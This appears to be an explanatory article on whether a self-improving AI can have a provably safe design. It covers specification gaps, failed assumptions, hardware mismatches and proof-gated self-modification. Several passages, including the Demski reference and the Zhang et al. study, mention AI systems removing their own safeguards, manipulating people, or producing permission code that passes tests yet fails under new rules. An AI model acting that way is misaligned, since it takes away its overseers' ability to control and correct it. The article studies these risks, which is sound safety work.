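# Can a self-improving AI system have a provably safe design yet uncertain outcomes?

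## What it means to prove a self-improving AI safe

A self-improving AI system changes itself to perform better. It may change its code, its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or the tools and written instructions around it, and any such change is a self-modification. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term recursive self-improvement for agents that get better both at their tasks and at improving themselves. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a formal description of a system meets a formal statement of what the system must or must not do, usually with a computer checking the proof.

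A program that can rewrite itself can rewrite whatever made it safe, and tests of the current version are weak evidence about later ones. A proof might still hold for later versions, but it covers only the design as described. The outcome, meaning what happens in the world once the system runs, also depends on what the description left out.

Partial self-improvement is already routine in late 2026. Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though parts of the work were becoming automated. AI now generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, went further than the October report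 and called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The evaluation group METR estimated that models at Anthropic, another leading developer, were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, though the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Some smaller research systems edit themselves directly. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one, SICA, a coding agent that edits its own entire codebase. None of this rests on design proofs. Google relies on human review of the code, and the self-editing agents mostly rely on what *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes as a fixed verifier or benchmark.

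### From a specification to a checked proof

An imaginary reservoir shows what a design proof would involve. A dam holds back a river, and a computer controls the spillway, the channel that lets water out before it reaches the top of the dam. Every hour the controller receives a forecast of the water level and commands the spillway to open or close.

The engineers begin with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Write *f*(*t*) for the forecast at hour *t*, *L* for the limit above which the water is too high, and *u*(*t*) for the command to the spillway. The specification is then:

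for every hour *t*, if *f*(*t*) > *L*, then *u*(*t*) = open.

Next they need a formal description of the controller, in a language in which every phrase has an exact mathematical meaning. Here the description is one line: read *f*(*t*); if it is greater than *L*, command "open"; otherwise command "closed".

The proof has two cases. If the forecast is above the limit, the program takes its first branch and the command is "open", as the specification requires. If the forecast is at or below the limit, the specification requires nothing. These cases cover every possible forecast, and the argument doesn't depend on the particular hour, so it holds for every hour the controller runs. Testing gives a weaker guarantee because it checks only the forecasts tried, even if there are a million of them. This is a design proof, meaning a proof that a system's design, as formally described, meets its specification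 under stated assumptions.

Real controllers have thousands of lines of code and many internal states, so proofs about them are far too long for a person to check carefully. Engineers instead give the finished proof to a proof checker, a program that confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A checker is sound if every design it approves meets the specification, so an unsound checker can let bad designs through. It is complete if it approves every design that meets the specification, so an incomplete checker can reject good designs.

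The reservoir system uses AI to forecast the water level. Nobody knows how to write down rules that turn rainfall, snow depth and soil moisture into tomorrow's level, so the engineers fit a model to thirty years of records. This model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules its designers wrote. The spillway rule, which the design proof covers, is the verified core. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested a similar division in 2013. In a note to *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, MIRI wrote that perhaps only the top control layer of an early general AI would lend itself to correctness proofs.

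The system now improves itself by retraining the forecaster each spring on recent records and proposing to install the new version. A gate (here, the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification, not a part of the dam) compares the two forecasters' average error over the past year and keeps the one with the lower error. The theorem about the controller still holds after every replacement because it applies to any number supplied as *f*(*t*), whatever its source. The engineers can therefore prove the theorem once and leave the forecaster free to change.

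### How the dam overflows without breaking the theorem

Suppose the top of the dam is at 100 metres and the limit *L* is at 95. After several dry years, the retrained forecaster fits those years better than its predecessor, with an average error of 12 centimetres against 20, so it passes the gate. It is more accurate on nearly every day. But on the rare day when heavy rain falls on melting snow, which the recent records hardly contain, its forecast is eight metres too low.

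On one such day, the water is on its way to 101 metres. The old forecaster would have predicted 97, which is too low but still high enough to open the spillway. The new one predicts 93, so the spillway stays closed. Some hours later the forecast climbs past 95 and the controller opens the spillway at once, exactly as proved, but by then the river is bringing in water faster than the spillway can release it, and the dam overflows.

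The log shows no violation of the specification in any hour. When the forecast was 93, the specification required nothing, and when the forecast passed 95, the spillway opened. The proof contains no error, and the checker worked correctly. The failure was a false acceptance, meaning that the gate approved a harmful modification. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only the forecast, *f*(*t*), and doesn't relate *f*(*t*) to the actual water level, so even a forecaster that returned zero every hour would satisfy the specification.

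A stronger theorem would show that the water behind the dam never rises above 100 metres, which is what people care about. Proving it requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here the model would be an equation for how the water level changes with inflow and outflow, plus an assumed maximum inflow. The theorem would be worth having, but it would hold for the real dam only to the extent that the equation and the assumed maximum are accurate for the river, and only if the spillway motor turns when the controller commands it to.

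### Two claims under one word

People use "provably safe" AI to mean at least two things. Some mean that the designers prove the system harmless before they switch it on. Others mean that the system itself must prove, before it replaces any part of itself, that the new version will pursue the same goals as the old. Proving harmlessness requires a formal definition of harm and a formal description of the world in which harm might occur. Proving that goals are preserved is still difficult, but it is a more modest aim because it compares two programs, which are already mathematical objects.

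The goal-preservation claim owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI. He stated it most fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted around 2006 and published in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). He was answering people who held that a friendly AI is impossible because a sufficiently powerful one could rewrite its own source code and break any constraint. Yudkowsky replied that being able to change one's goals does not give one a motive to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not currently want people to die. An AI could still change its goals by accident, and proof is meant to address that risk.

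His model was the computer chip. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it ships, so it has reason to prove the design correct beforehand. When he wrote, neither people nor machines could do this alone. Automatic theorem provers faced too many possible next steps, and human mathematicians could handle harder arguments but made mistakes. So engineers split the work. A human picks the next lemma, a small intermediate result on the way to the theorem. A complicated program then finds a formal proof of that lemma, and a simple program checks every step. Only the simple program has to be trustworthy, because if the human chooses badly or the prover has a bug, the worst result is a proof that fails the check. *The FM9001 Microprocessor Proof*, a technical report on one such chip, gives an idea of the labour involved, since it includes whole libraries of results about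 natural numbers and integers.

This method suits a system that rewrites itself because a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, whereas a human reader who misses one error in every million steps will almost certainly miss some in the longer proof. Yudkowsky had explained the reason more carefully in a mailing-list comment of September 2005, which MIRI reprints. He wrote that formal proof does not give certainty, because the axioms might be inconsistent, but that if they are consistent, "there are no independent sources of failure" along the way. He hoped that an AI able to reason at least as well as a human mathematician could prove its own rewrites correct in the same way and so stay, in the phrase of the later chapter, "knowably stable in its goals" through a great many self-modifications. Without such proofs, even a small risk at each modification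 would add up.

A proof that a rewrite preserves the system's goals works equally well for good goals and bad ones. In his chapter, Yudkowsky distinguishes technical failure, where a system does not work the way its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, where they set out to build the wrong thing. Proofs of goal preservation guard against a kind of technical failure. They do not prevent philosophical failure and might make it worse, since a system that reliably keeps its goals will also keep mistaken ones.

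Proofs about an AI's design were easy to confuse with proofs about its effects on the world, and some of Yudkowsky's wording added to the confusion. In October 2008 he wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. That December he described a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and "noncatastrophic" sounds like a promise about the world. By 2013 MIRI was arguing that proofs add confidence without guaranteeing anything. It at first reported that it could not find Yudkowsky using the words "provably Friendly", but a year later a reader supplied the 2008 passages and MIRI added them to the page. MIRI thought he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in it, and not proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. The 2005 comment supports this reading because it is about rewrites.

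At the reservoir, the goal-preservation claim was true because every retraining left the spillway rule unchanged, but the harmlessness claim was false because the valley flooded.

### Kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertain" is as loose a word as "provable", and some kinds of uncertainty are no cause for worry. In an example from Yudkowsky's chapter, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict where the car will end up. Similarly, nobody can say in advance which proof a theorem prover will find, but this does not matter because the checker accepts only valid ones. Some of this unpredictability comes with any system that is better at a task than its designers, because they would have little need for the system if they could work out each of its moves beforehand. A design proof can assure the quality of actions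 that nobody can predict, but only if someone has written that quality into the specification. For example, it can establish that the spillway will open whenever the forecast exceeds 95 metres, even though nobody knows in which hours of next year that will happen.

In other cases, the outcome is uncertain but the chance of failure is known. Suppose the builders made the spillway large enough for every flood except those so large that the chance of one in a given year is one in a thousand. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in fifty years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, a little under 5%. The people living in the valley can't know whether it will stay dry for those fifty years, but they can decide whether 5% is acceptable, buy insurance, or pay for a bigger spillway. A theorem that the chance of failure is at most 5% is as rigorous as any other, given the probabilities used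 to derive it.

The difficult case is an outcome whose chance of failure is unknown. The retrained forecaster was about to meet a storm unlike those in its recent records, and its average error of 12 centimetres didn't show how often it would fail in such a storm. The operators' measurements were consistent with a failure rate of one in a hundred or one in two. Known chances can also become unknown. The figure of one in a thousand was calculated from past floods, and if the valley's climate shifts, it will no longer describe the river even though the calculation is still correct. Self-modification makes this happen faster, because each retraining replaces the component on which the operators had been gathering statistics, so last year's failure rate is for a forecaster no longer in use.

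## What a proof of a design establishes about the running machine

At the reservoir, the proof was correct and the valley still flooded, because the specification covered the forecast and not the water. A specification is only one of the places where a running machine can part company with a proof about its design. Let *D* be the formal description of a system, *S* its specification, and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ the assumptions that the proof uses. Every design proof then establishes a statement of this form:

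if *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ, then *D* meets *S*.

The theorem is about the design *D*, so it supports conclusions about the running machine only if four more things are true: the assumptions hold, the machine behaves as *D* describes, the specification *S* covers everything people wanted from the system, and the proof contains no mistakes. A proof checker helps only with the last of these.

A theorem remains true when one of its assumptions turns out to be false, but engineers can no longer use it to conclude anything about the running machine. Similarly, "If it is raining, the street is wet" is true during a drought, but it gives nobody a reason to expect the street to be wet or dry.

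### Assuming that a problem is hard

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof about how hard it is to break. The user picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret, and publishes their product *n*. To encrypt a message, represented as a number *m*, the sender squares *m*, divides by *n* and transmits the remainder. Decrypting the message means finding a number whose square leaves that remainder. This is easy with the two primes, and Rabin proved that anyone who can do it efficiently without them can also factor *n* efficiently.

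The proof shows that an attacker with a program that finds square roots modulo *n* could use it to factor *n*. The attacker picks a random number *r*, squares it, and gives the program the remainder modulo *n*. The program returns some *s* whose square leaves the same remainder, so *n* divides *s*² − *r*², which equals (*s* − *r*)(*s* + *r*). Nearly every square modulo *n* has four roots, and the program's input doesn't reveal which of them was *r*. So half the time *s* is neither *r* nor *n* − *r*, and then *s* − *r* shares exactly one prime factor with *n*, which Euclid's algorithm for common divisors finds almost instantly. For example, if *n* = 77 and *r* = 10, the square is 100, which leaves 23, and the four roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the program returns 32, the difference is 22, whose greatest common divisor with 77 is 11, and the attacker has factored *n*. If it returns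 10 or 67, the attempt fails and the attacker tries another *r*.

Equivalently, if factoring *n* is hard, then so is breaking the scheme. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. MIRI pointed out that cryptographers still called such schemes "provably secure", which misleads people who take "proof" to mean a chain of reasoning from the axioms.

The evidence for assumptions like this one is weaker than an outsider might guess. Bill Gasarch reviewed some of it in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. One conjecture holds that no algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero substantially faster than the known algorithms do. Apart from his own opinion, the only support Gasarch offered for it was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without success, which he called worth noting but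 "not mathematical evidence".

In October 2026, a widely used assumption of this sort turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. With *n* variables, trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that no method does fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows only like *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Divided by *n*, that exponent shrinks towards zero, so for any *c* greater than zero, the exponent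 is below *cn* once *n* is large enough. OpenAI also published a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Theorists had based many results on ETH. One of Fortnow's examples is a theorem about cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The theorem is that if ETH is true, solving the clique problem on a network of *n* points takes time exponential in *n*. The proof is still valid, but ETH has turned out to be false, so the theorem is no longer a reason to think the clique problem is that hard. It isn't a reason to think the problem is easy either, since, as Fortnow noted, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

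Ten years earlier, in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the strong version of ETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. That forecast was reasonable and held for a decade, but it was based on what people had tried, and AI systems have since joined the search for faster algorithms. A safety argument that depends on nobody finding a fast algorithm now also depends on AI systems not finding one.

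An assumption in a safety proof can turn out to be false without making the actual machine less safe. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out when the new algorithm starts to beat brute force. The algorithm performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input with that many. If a device's safety had relied on 3-SAT being hard at the sizes the device uses, this algorithm would not make it less safe. Its owners would have lost their argument for its safety, though, and would want a new one because a better algorithm might follow.

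### A specification that asks for too little

WPA2 is the security standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. These messages confirm that each side holds the network's secret and give both a new session key for encrypting what follows. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved this handshake secure, by which they meant that the session key stays secret and neither side is communicating with an impostor. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens at KU Leuven broke the handshake, but their attack did not contradict either claim.

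When the third message arrives, the phone sends the fourth and then installs the session key. Radio links drop messages, so the access point sends the third again if it doesn't receive the fourth. Many phones responded by installing the same key a second time, which also reset the counter that numbers their packets. The cipher combines the key with the packet number to produce a string of bits, *K*, and then adds *K* to the packet bit by bit, an operation written ⊕. If the counter restarts under the same key, *K* repeats. An attacker between the phone and the access point can force this by holding back the fourth message. The phone then sends two different packets as *P*₁ ⊕ *K* and *P*₂ ⊕ *K*. Adding the two together cancels *K* and leaves *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂, so anyone who can guess the contents of one packet can read the other, and a lot of network traffic is easy to guess.

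The attacker never learns the session key and never impersonates anyone during the handshake, as the Stanford group had proved. But the specification did not require the phone to install each key only once. The formal description left out key installation, so the proof could not have revealed the problem. A small fix made devices refuse to install a key they were already using.

Rabin's scheme had a gap of the same type. MIRI recounts that Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the scheme by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. The attack follows Rabin's own proof. The attacker squares a random *r*, divides by *n*, and sends the remainder to the user, who decrypts it by finding a square root. Half the time, that root lets the attacker factor *n*. The proof used a hypothetical program for finding square roots, which nobody was supposed to have,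 but in Rivest's attack the user does the program's job. The theorem remained true, but its definition of breaking the scheme left out attackers who can get messages of their choice decrypted.

### Hardware that differs from its description

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are packed closely together. In a rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of cells repeatedly, fast enough to disturb the charge in the rows between them and flip some of the bits there. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a simplified version with three cells in a row. Someone proves from the circuit diagram that a program cannot change cell 2. The program then changes cells 1 and 3 rapidly until cell 2 changes, without ever writing to it.

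Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, identified the assumption that fails here. The formal description of the computer implicitly assumes that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. This is easy to overlook because it is roughly what people mean by "memory". Murray and van Oorschot also argued that the attack does not refute the proof. A proof is a deduction about a mathematical model, and no observation of a physical chip can overturn a valid deduction. The attack refutes the claim that the chip behaves like the model, which only observation could ever have supported.

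They described a second case, in which the researchers partly anticipated the problem. An operating system's kernel is its central program, which divides memory and processor time among all the others. In November 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, Murray and several colleagues finished a proof meant to show that one such kernel, seL4, could stop programs in separate compartments from passing information to one another. In the write-up, they warned that the theorem might hold even if information leaked through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. They gave the example of someone making a mistake when moving seL4 to a new type of processor.

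Within a month Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor they had already verified. The description of the hardware left out the processor's exclusive monitor, a small piece of state that two special instructions use, because the kernel did not use it. For the same reason the kernel did not clear it when switching between programs, so one program could leave a signal there for the next. The researchers then took a much fuller description of the processor, which others had tested against real chips, and used a further proof to search it for any other state that the kernel needed to clear. This is a good use of a proof, but it can find only state that the fuller description includes.

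Errors in describing the outside world, such as a wrong figure for the river's maximum inflow, cause the same kind of failure, and the world is much harder to describe than a processor.

### Mistakes in the proof and in the checking

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong, so it establishes nothing. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the signature scheme was easy to break. MIRI, which uses the case as a warning, notes that the error was in a four-page proof of a single theorem.

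The standard remedy for errors in proofs is to check them by machine. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Chlipala, 2018) points out that one general-purpose checker can check proofs about machine code, network protocols and access rules, so people do not have to trust a new program for each kind of proof. If Boldyreva's group had written their argument for a sound checker, it would have rejected the faulty step.

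But a checker runs inside other software, and that software can misreport the result. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an example in the tools for a system called IronFleet. A build program ran the verifier on each file and searched its output for errors, but stopped reading at the line that counts errors in the file. If the prover crashed, the build program missed the message reporting the crash, read an error count of zero, and accepted the file as verified. In this state it would accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, although the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs had nothing wrong with it.

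### Looking for bugs in verified software

That discovery came from a larger study in which Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. In these systems, several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when messages go missing or machines crash. The protocols for doing this are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers read the code and the specifications, wrote test cases, and built a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors from the operating system. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols in particular.

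They found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol. Eleven were in what they called the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications.

Nine of the shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. Verdi's servers periodically saved a snapshot of their data, but they erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between destroyed both. Another Verdi bug was in code that a tool had generated directly from the verified program. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that collected the missing entries called itself so many times that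 it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not account for the function's stack use.

One of the specification bugs shows how easily developers can leave out a requirement. Applications generally expect a system like IronFleet to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. When the researchers changed seven lines to switch the feature off, the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug, because they understood the property they had proved as not including exactly-once behaviour. The disagreement is a reason to worry, since someone building on IronFleet might well have assumed that the property did include it.

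For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems that had no proofs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warned against comparing the totals. The unverified systems are large products with many users and many more features, while the verified ones are research prototypes, and the bugs were found in different ways. The verified sample is also small, at three systems and 16 bugs. Still, these limitations do not easily explain where the bugs were. The proofs covered the hardest code, and eight months of searching found no bugs in it.

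Tests of compilers allow a fairer comparison, because every compiler was given the same kind of test. A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If one compiler's translation gave a different result from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

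Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages have a machine-checked proof that they preserve the meaning of the program. They found six mistranslation bugs in its front end, which reads the source program and had no proof at the time. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction stores a number in a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing lower than −32,768. The description omitted this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, caught the error. CompCert also crashed on a handful of programs.

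Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. Csmith mainly targets those stages, and it had found bugs there in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the development version, and it was the only compiler they tried in which they found no mistranslations.

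### Whether anyone can prove a running program correct

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that program verification rested on a confusion. In his account, a proof draws conclusions about abstract objects from axioms about them. If the machine is abstract, the axioms can hold by definition, and a programmer can prove that a program does the right thing on it. But what a program does on a physical computer depends on how the chips behave. People learn this by observation, and a later observation can always contradict what they had concluded. Fetzer concluded that people can prove at most that a program will behave correctly on a physical machine if the machine has certain properties, and that whether it has them is an empirical question.

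Fetzer distinguished deductions about models from claims about the world, and Rowhammer, which researchers reported in 2014, could serve as an illustration. Murray and van Oorschot, who want verification to succeed, drew much the same distinction.

The usual reply accepts Fetzer's conclusion but denies that it makes proofs pointless, because a conditional proof still leaves fewer things that might be wrong. Gerwin Klein, who led the original verification of seL4, told an audience of non-specialists in 2009 that the proof was no absolute guarantee, but that it did "take 7,500 lines of C code out of the equation". Anyone attacking or auditing the system now had to look at the assumptions.

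Bug studies published since the 1988 debate support this. Fonseca and colleagues traced the bugs they found to interface components that were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. Their testing tools for those components could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Chlipala added that the list of assumptions can be shortened further. If engineers prove both the software and the processor correct against the same description of the processor, the final theorem about the two together need not mention that description, and a mistake in it would show up as a failed proof. He also argued that an imperfect specification protects against more than it appears to. A program with a buffer overflow, a common flaw that lets an attacker take control, will violate almost any theorem about its behavior, so proving even a modest theorem rules out the flaw.

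A shorter list of assumptions helps only people who can understand it. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week of work to understand the statement of the main seL4 theorem. Some assumptions appear on no list because they are hidden in the formal description, which runs to about 7,000 lines for one ARM processor. Nobody knows how to measure how much assurance a proof still gives once one of its assumptions has failed. For example, the seL4 theorem about information leaks assumes that the operator has disabled device interrupts, the signals hardware sends to make the processor respond. Many users need interrupts and care only about keeping memory separate. A version of the theorem for them may well be true, but nobody had proved it when Murray and van Oorschot wrote, and the existing theorem gave those users no assurance.

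Fetzer was right that we can't be certain about a physical machine, but a proof can still be useful without providing certainty. For example, an engineer choosing between two compilers has good reason to prefer the one in which six years of random testing found no faults.

A system that modifies itself makes the shorter list harder to keep. Murray and van Oorschot noted that changing one line of code can invalidate a large amount of formal reasoning, and such a system changes its code all the time. It may also change things that the proof only assumes. Retraining the reservoir's forecaster did not affect the theorem, which held for any forecast. But suppose the system rewrites the code that carries the controller's command to the spillway motor. The theorem about the controller remains true, and the checker has nothing new to check. But the engineers tested the old code, not its replacement,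 and Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in this kind of component.

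## Allowing only self-modifications that have been proved

Engineers could require a formal proof that each self-modification meets some condition, such as preserving the system's goals. A proof checker in the gate would block any change that lacked one. Demski's *Understanding Trust* gives a general reason for this kind of protection. An AI system that is safe at the start might later remove its own safeguards, by modifying itself or by manipulating people, so its designers also have to make the safety last.

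Yudkowsky's argument for requiring proof is mostly arithmetic. If each change independently has a probability *p* of corrupting the system's goals, the goals survive *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a million, the probability of survival is 99.9% after a thousand changes, about 37% after a million, and effectively zero (about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵) after a billion.

To have a 99% chance of surviving a billion changes, the system would need a *p* of about one in a hundred billion. Testing can't realistically establish a rate that low, because engineers would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it. Yudkowsky similarly wrote, when he introduced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), his paper with Herreshoff, that statistical tests like average scores on a set of problems do not suit changes that could be catastrophic, such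 as those to the code that represents the goals.

Proofs replace these separate risks with a shared one, because every proof relies on the same axioms and the same checker. Let *q* be the chance that there is an error in the axioms or the checker. If there is no error, every approved change has the property proved for it. The chance of survival is therefore at least 1 − *q*, regardless of the number of changes. If *q* is 1%, the chance of survival is at least 99% even after a billion changes.

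This works only if checking a proof adds almost no new risk each time. Yudkowsky thought that possible because a computer chip is nearly deterministic compared with the world outside it. But a stray electrical fault could turn a rejection into an acceptance, and that risk recurs with every check. Engineers can reduce it by having several computers check each proof. If three computers each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly accepting a proof, all three will wrongly accept it once in 10¹⁸ checks on average. A design fault that all three share would be part of *q*.

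### How far the arithmetic holds

The formula assumes that the risks from different changes are independent, and the answer can be very different if they aren't. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the system's way of judging changes has a flaw that corrupts its goals at every change, and that otherwise no change does harm. Each change still has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, but the chance that the goals survive a billion changes is 99.9999%, because all the changes share a single risk.

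Real failures can share causes in this way. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that control what an agent is allowed to do. In one example, the original program checks permission before every protected action. An optimised version stores the answer and checks again only when the version number of the agent's access token changes, which takes less computation and passes all the initial tests. The researchers then changed the rules, for instance by letting permission depend on a grant that someone else could withdraw without changing that number. Of 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were unsafe under the new rules, while the original programs remained correct. Programs edited by another model, Qwen3 Coder, also remained correct, so the failures depended on which model edited the programs as well as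 on the new rules.

Under the formula, a corrupted system also stays corrupted forever. In the same study, ordinary further editing soon repaired the unsafe programs. But when the system used old test scores to choose which program to run, the same unsafe programs stayed in use in 22 of 48 runs, even though every affected archive contained a correct one. Choosing by fresh tests under the new rules removed all 22 cases, although a separate set of tests still found 6 unsafe programs among the 48 chosen. Corrupted goals would be harder to repair than a bad permission check because, by the reasoning of Yudkowsky's murder pill, a system with the wrong goals has no motive to change them back. The repair would have to come from outside the system.

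Zhang and colleagues also report 14 cases in which the program in use had already failed and both proposed replacements failed too. Rejecting the replacements and keeping the current program restored safety in none of these cases, while going back to the original program restored it in all of them. Likewise, a gate that requires proofs keeps out bad changes but does not fix a system that was already bad.

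The risk per change might also fall over time. If the *k*th change has a chance *p*/*k*² of corrupting the goals, the risks of infinitely many changes add up to only about 1.64*p*. With *p* at one in a million, the goals would stay intact forever with a probability above 99.999%. Even if the risk fell only as *p*/*k*, the total after a billion changes would be about 21 in a million. So Yudkowsky's argument does not work against a system whose reliability improves fast enough. A system that reasons better may also vet its changes better. But it must use its older, weaker vetting to approve each improvement in vetting, and later changes may be larger and harder to understand.

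There may never be a billion changes. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that whether an AI seeks to improve itself depends on whether it first becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the danger of a misaligned AI, or to align the improved version. An AI that recognises the danger before it can align a successor has a reason not to build one. Salib thinks the safer orderings are much more likely, but accepts that some AIs might be able to improve themselves without recognising the risk. The count also depends partly on how engineers group the changes, since installing a thousand edits as one update lowers *n* and raises *p*.

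The number of changes matters because the shared risk is there from the start. If *q* is again 1% and *p* is one in a million, the separate risks come to only 0.1% after a thousand changes, so a system relying on proofs alone could be ten times more likely to fail than one relying on the unproved method. The two risks become equal at about 10,000 changes, and proofs have the advantage only after that. Engineers can demand a proof and also run tests, which should catch some of the errors caused by a bad axiom.

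The damage a bad axiom does depends on what is wrong with it. If the axioms contradict one another, ordinary logic can prove any statement from them, so the gate would accept any change for which someone found such a proof. An axiom can also be false without contradicting the others. If the permission programs had come with proofs based on the axiom that permission changes only when the version number does, the checker would have approved the optimised versions, and they would have failed together once the rules changed. A search for improvements makes such failures more likely, because changes that exploit a false axiom can look better than genuine improvements. The chance of harm from a false axiom can therefore grow with the number of changes, though it can't exceed *q*.

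### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) worked out a full design for a system that changes itself only when it has a proof. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

The machine starts with two programs that share the computer's time. One is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be quite crude. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for worthwhile changes to any of the machine's software, including the searcher itself. The goal is a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to the machine's situation. A typical choice is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

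*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t* and E is the expected value, meaning the average over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

The designers also supply axioms. Some specify how each hardware instruction changes memory. Others give the machine's initial code, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the resources each operation uses, the inputs that count as reward, and the utility function. The environment axioms state the designers' assumptions about how the world responds to the machine's outputs. The machine can contain a full description of its own code without circularity, just as a program can be written to print itself.

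The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that try to build proofs. They can extend a proof only in a few permitted ways, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory currently contains. Memory also stores inputs from the world, so proofs can draw on what the machine has observed. Because every permitted step is valid, the searcher never has to check a finished proof for mistakes.

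A technique can also write a candidate replacement program, which Schmidhuber called *switchprog*. The searcher is looking for a proof of what he called a target theorem:

*u*(run *switchprog* at time *t*₁) > *u*(keep the current code at time *t*₁).

The time *t*₁ lies slightly in the future, because checking the theorem and preparing the switch take time. When the searcher finds such a proof, a small routine confirms that *t*₁ has not yet passed, waits until then, and hands control to *switchprog*. That program may then rewrite nearly everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

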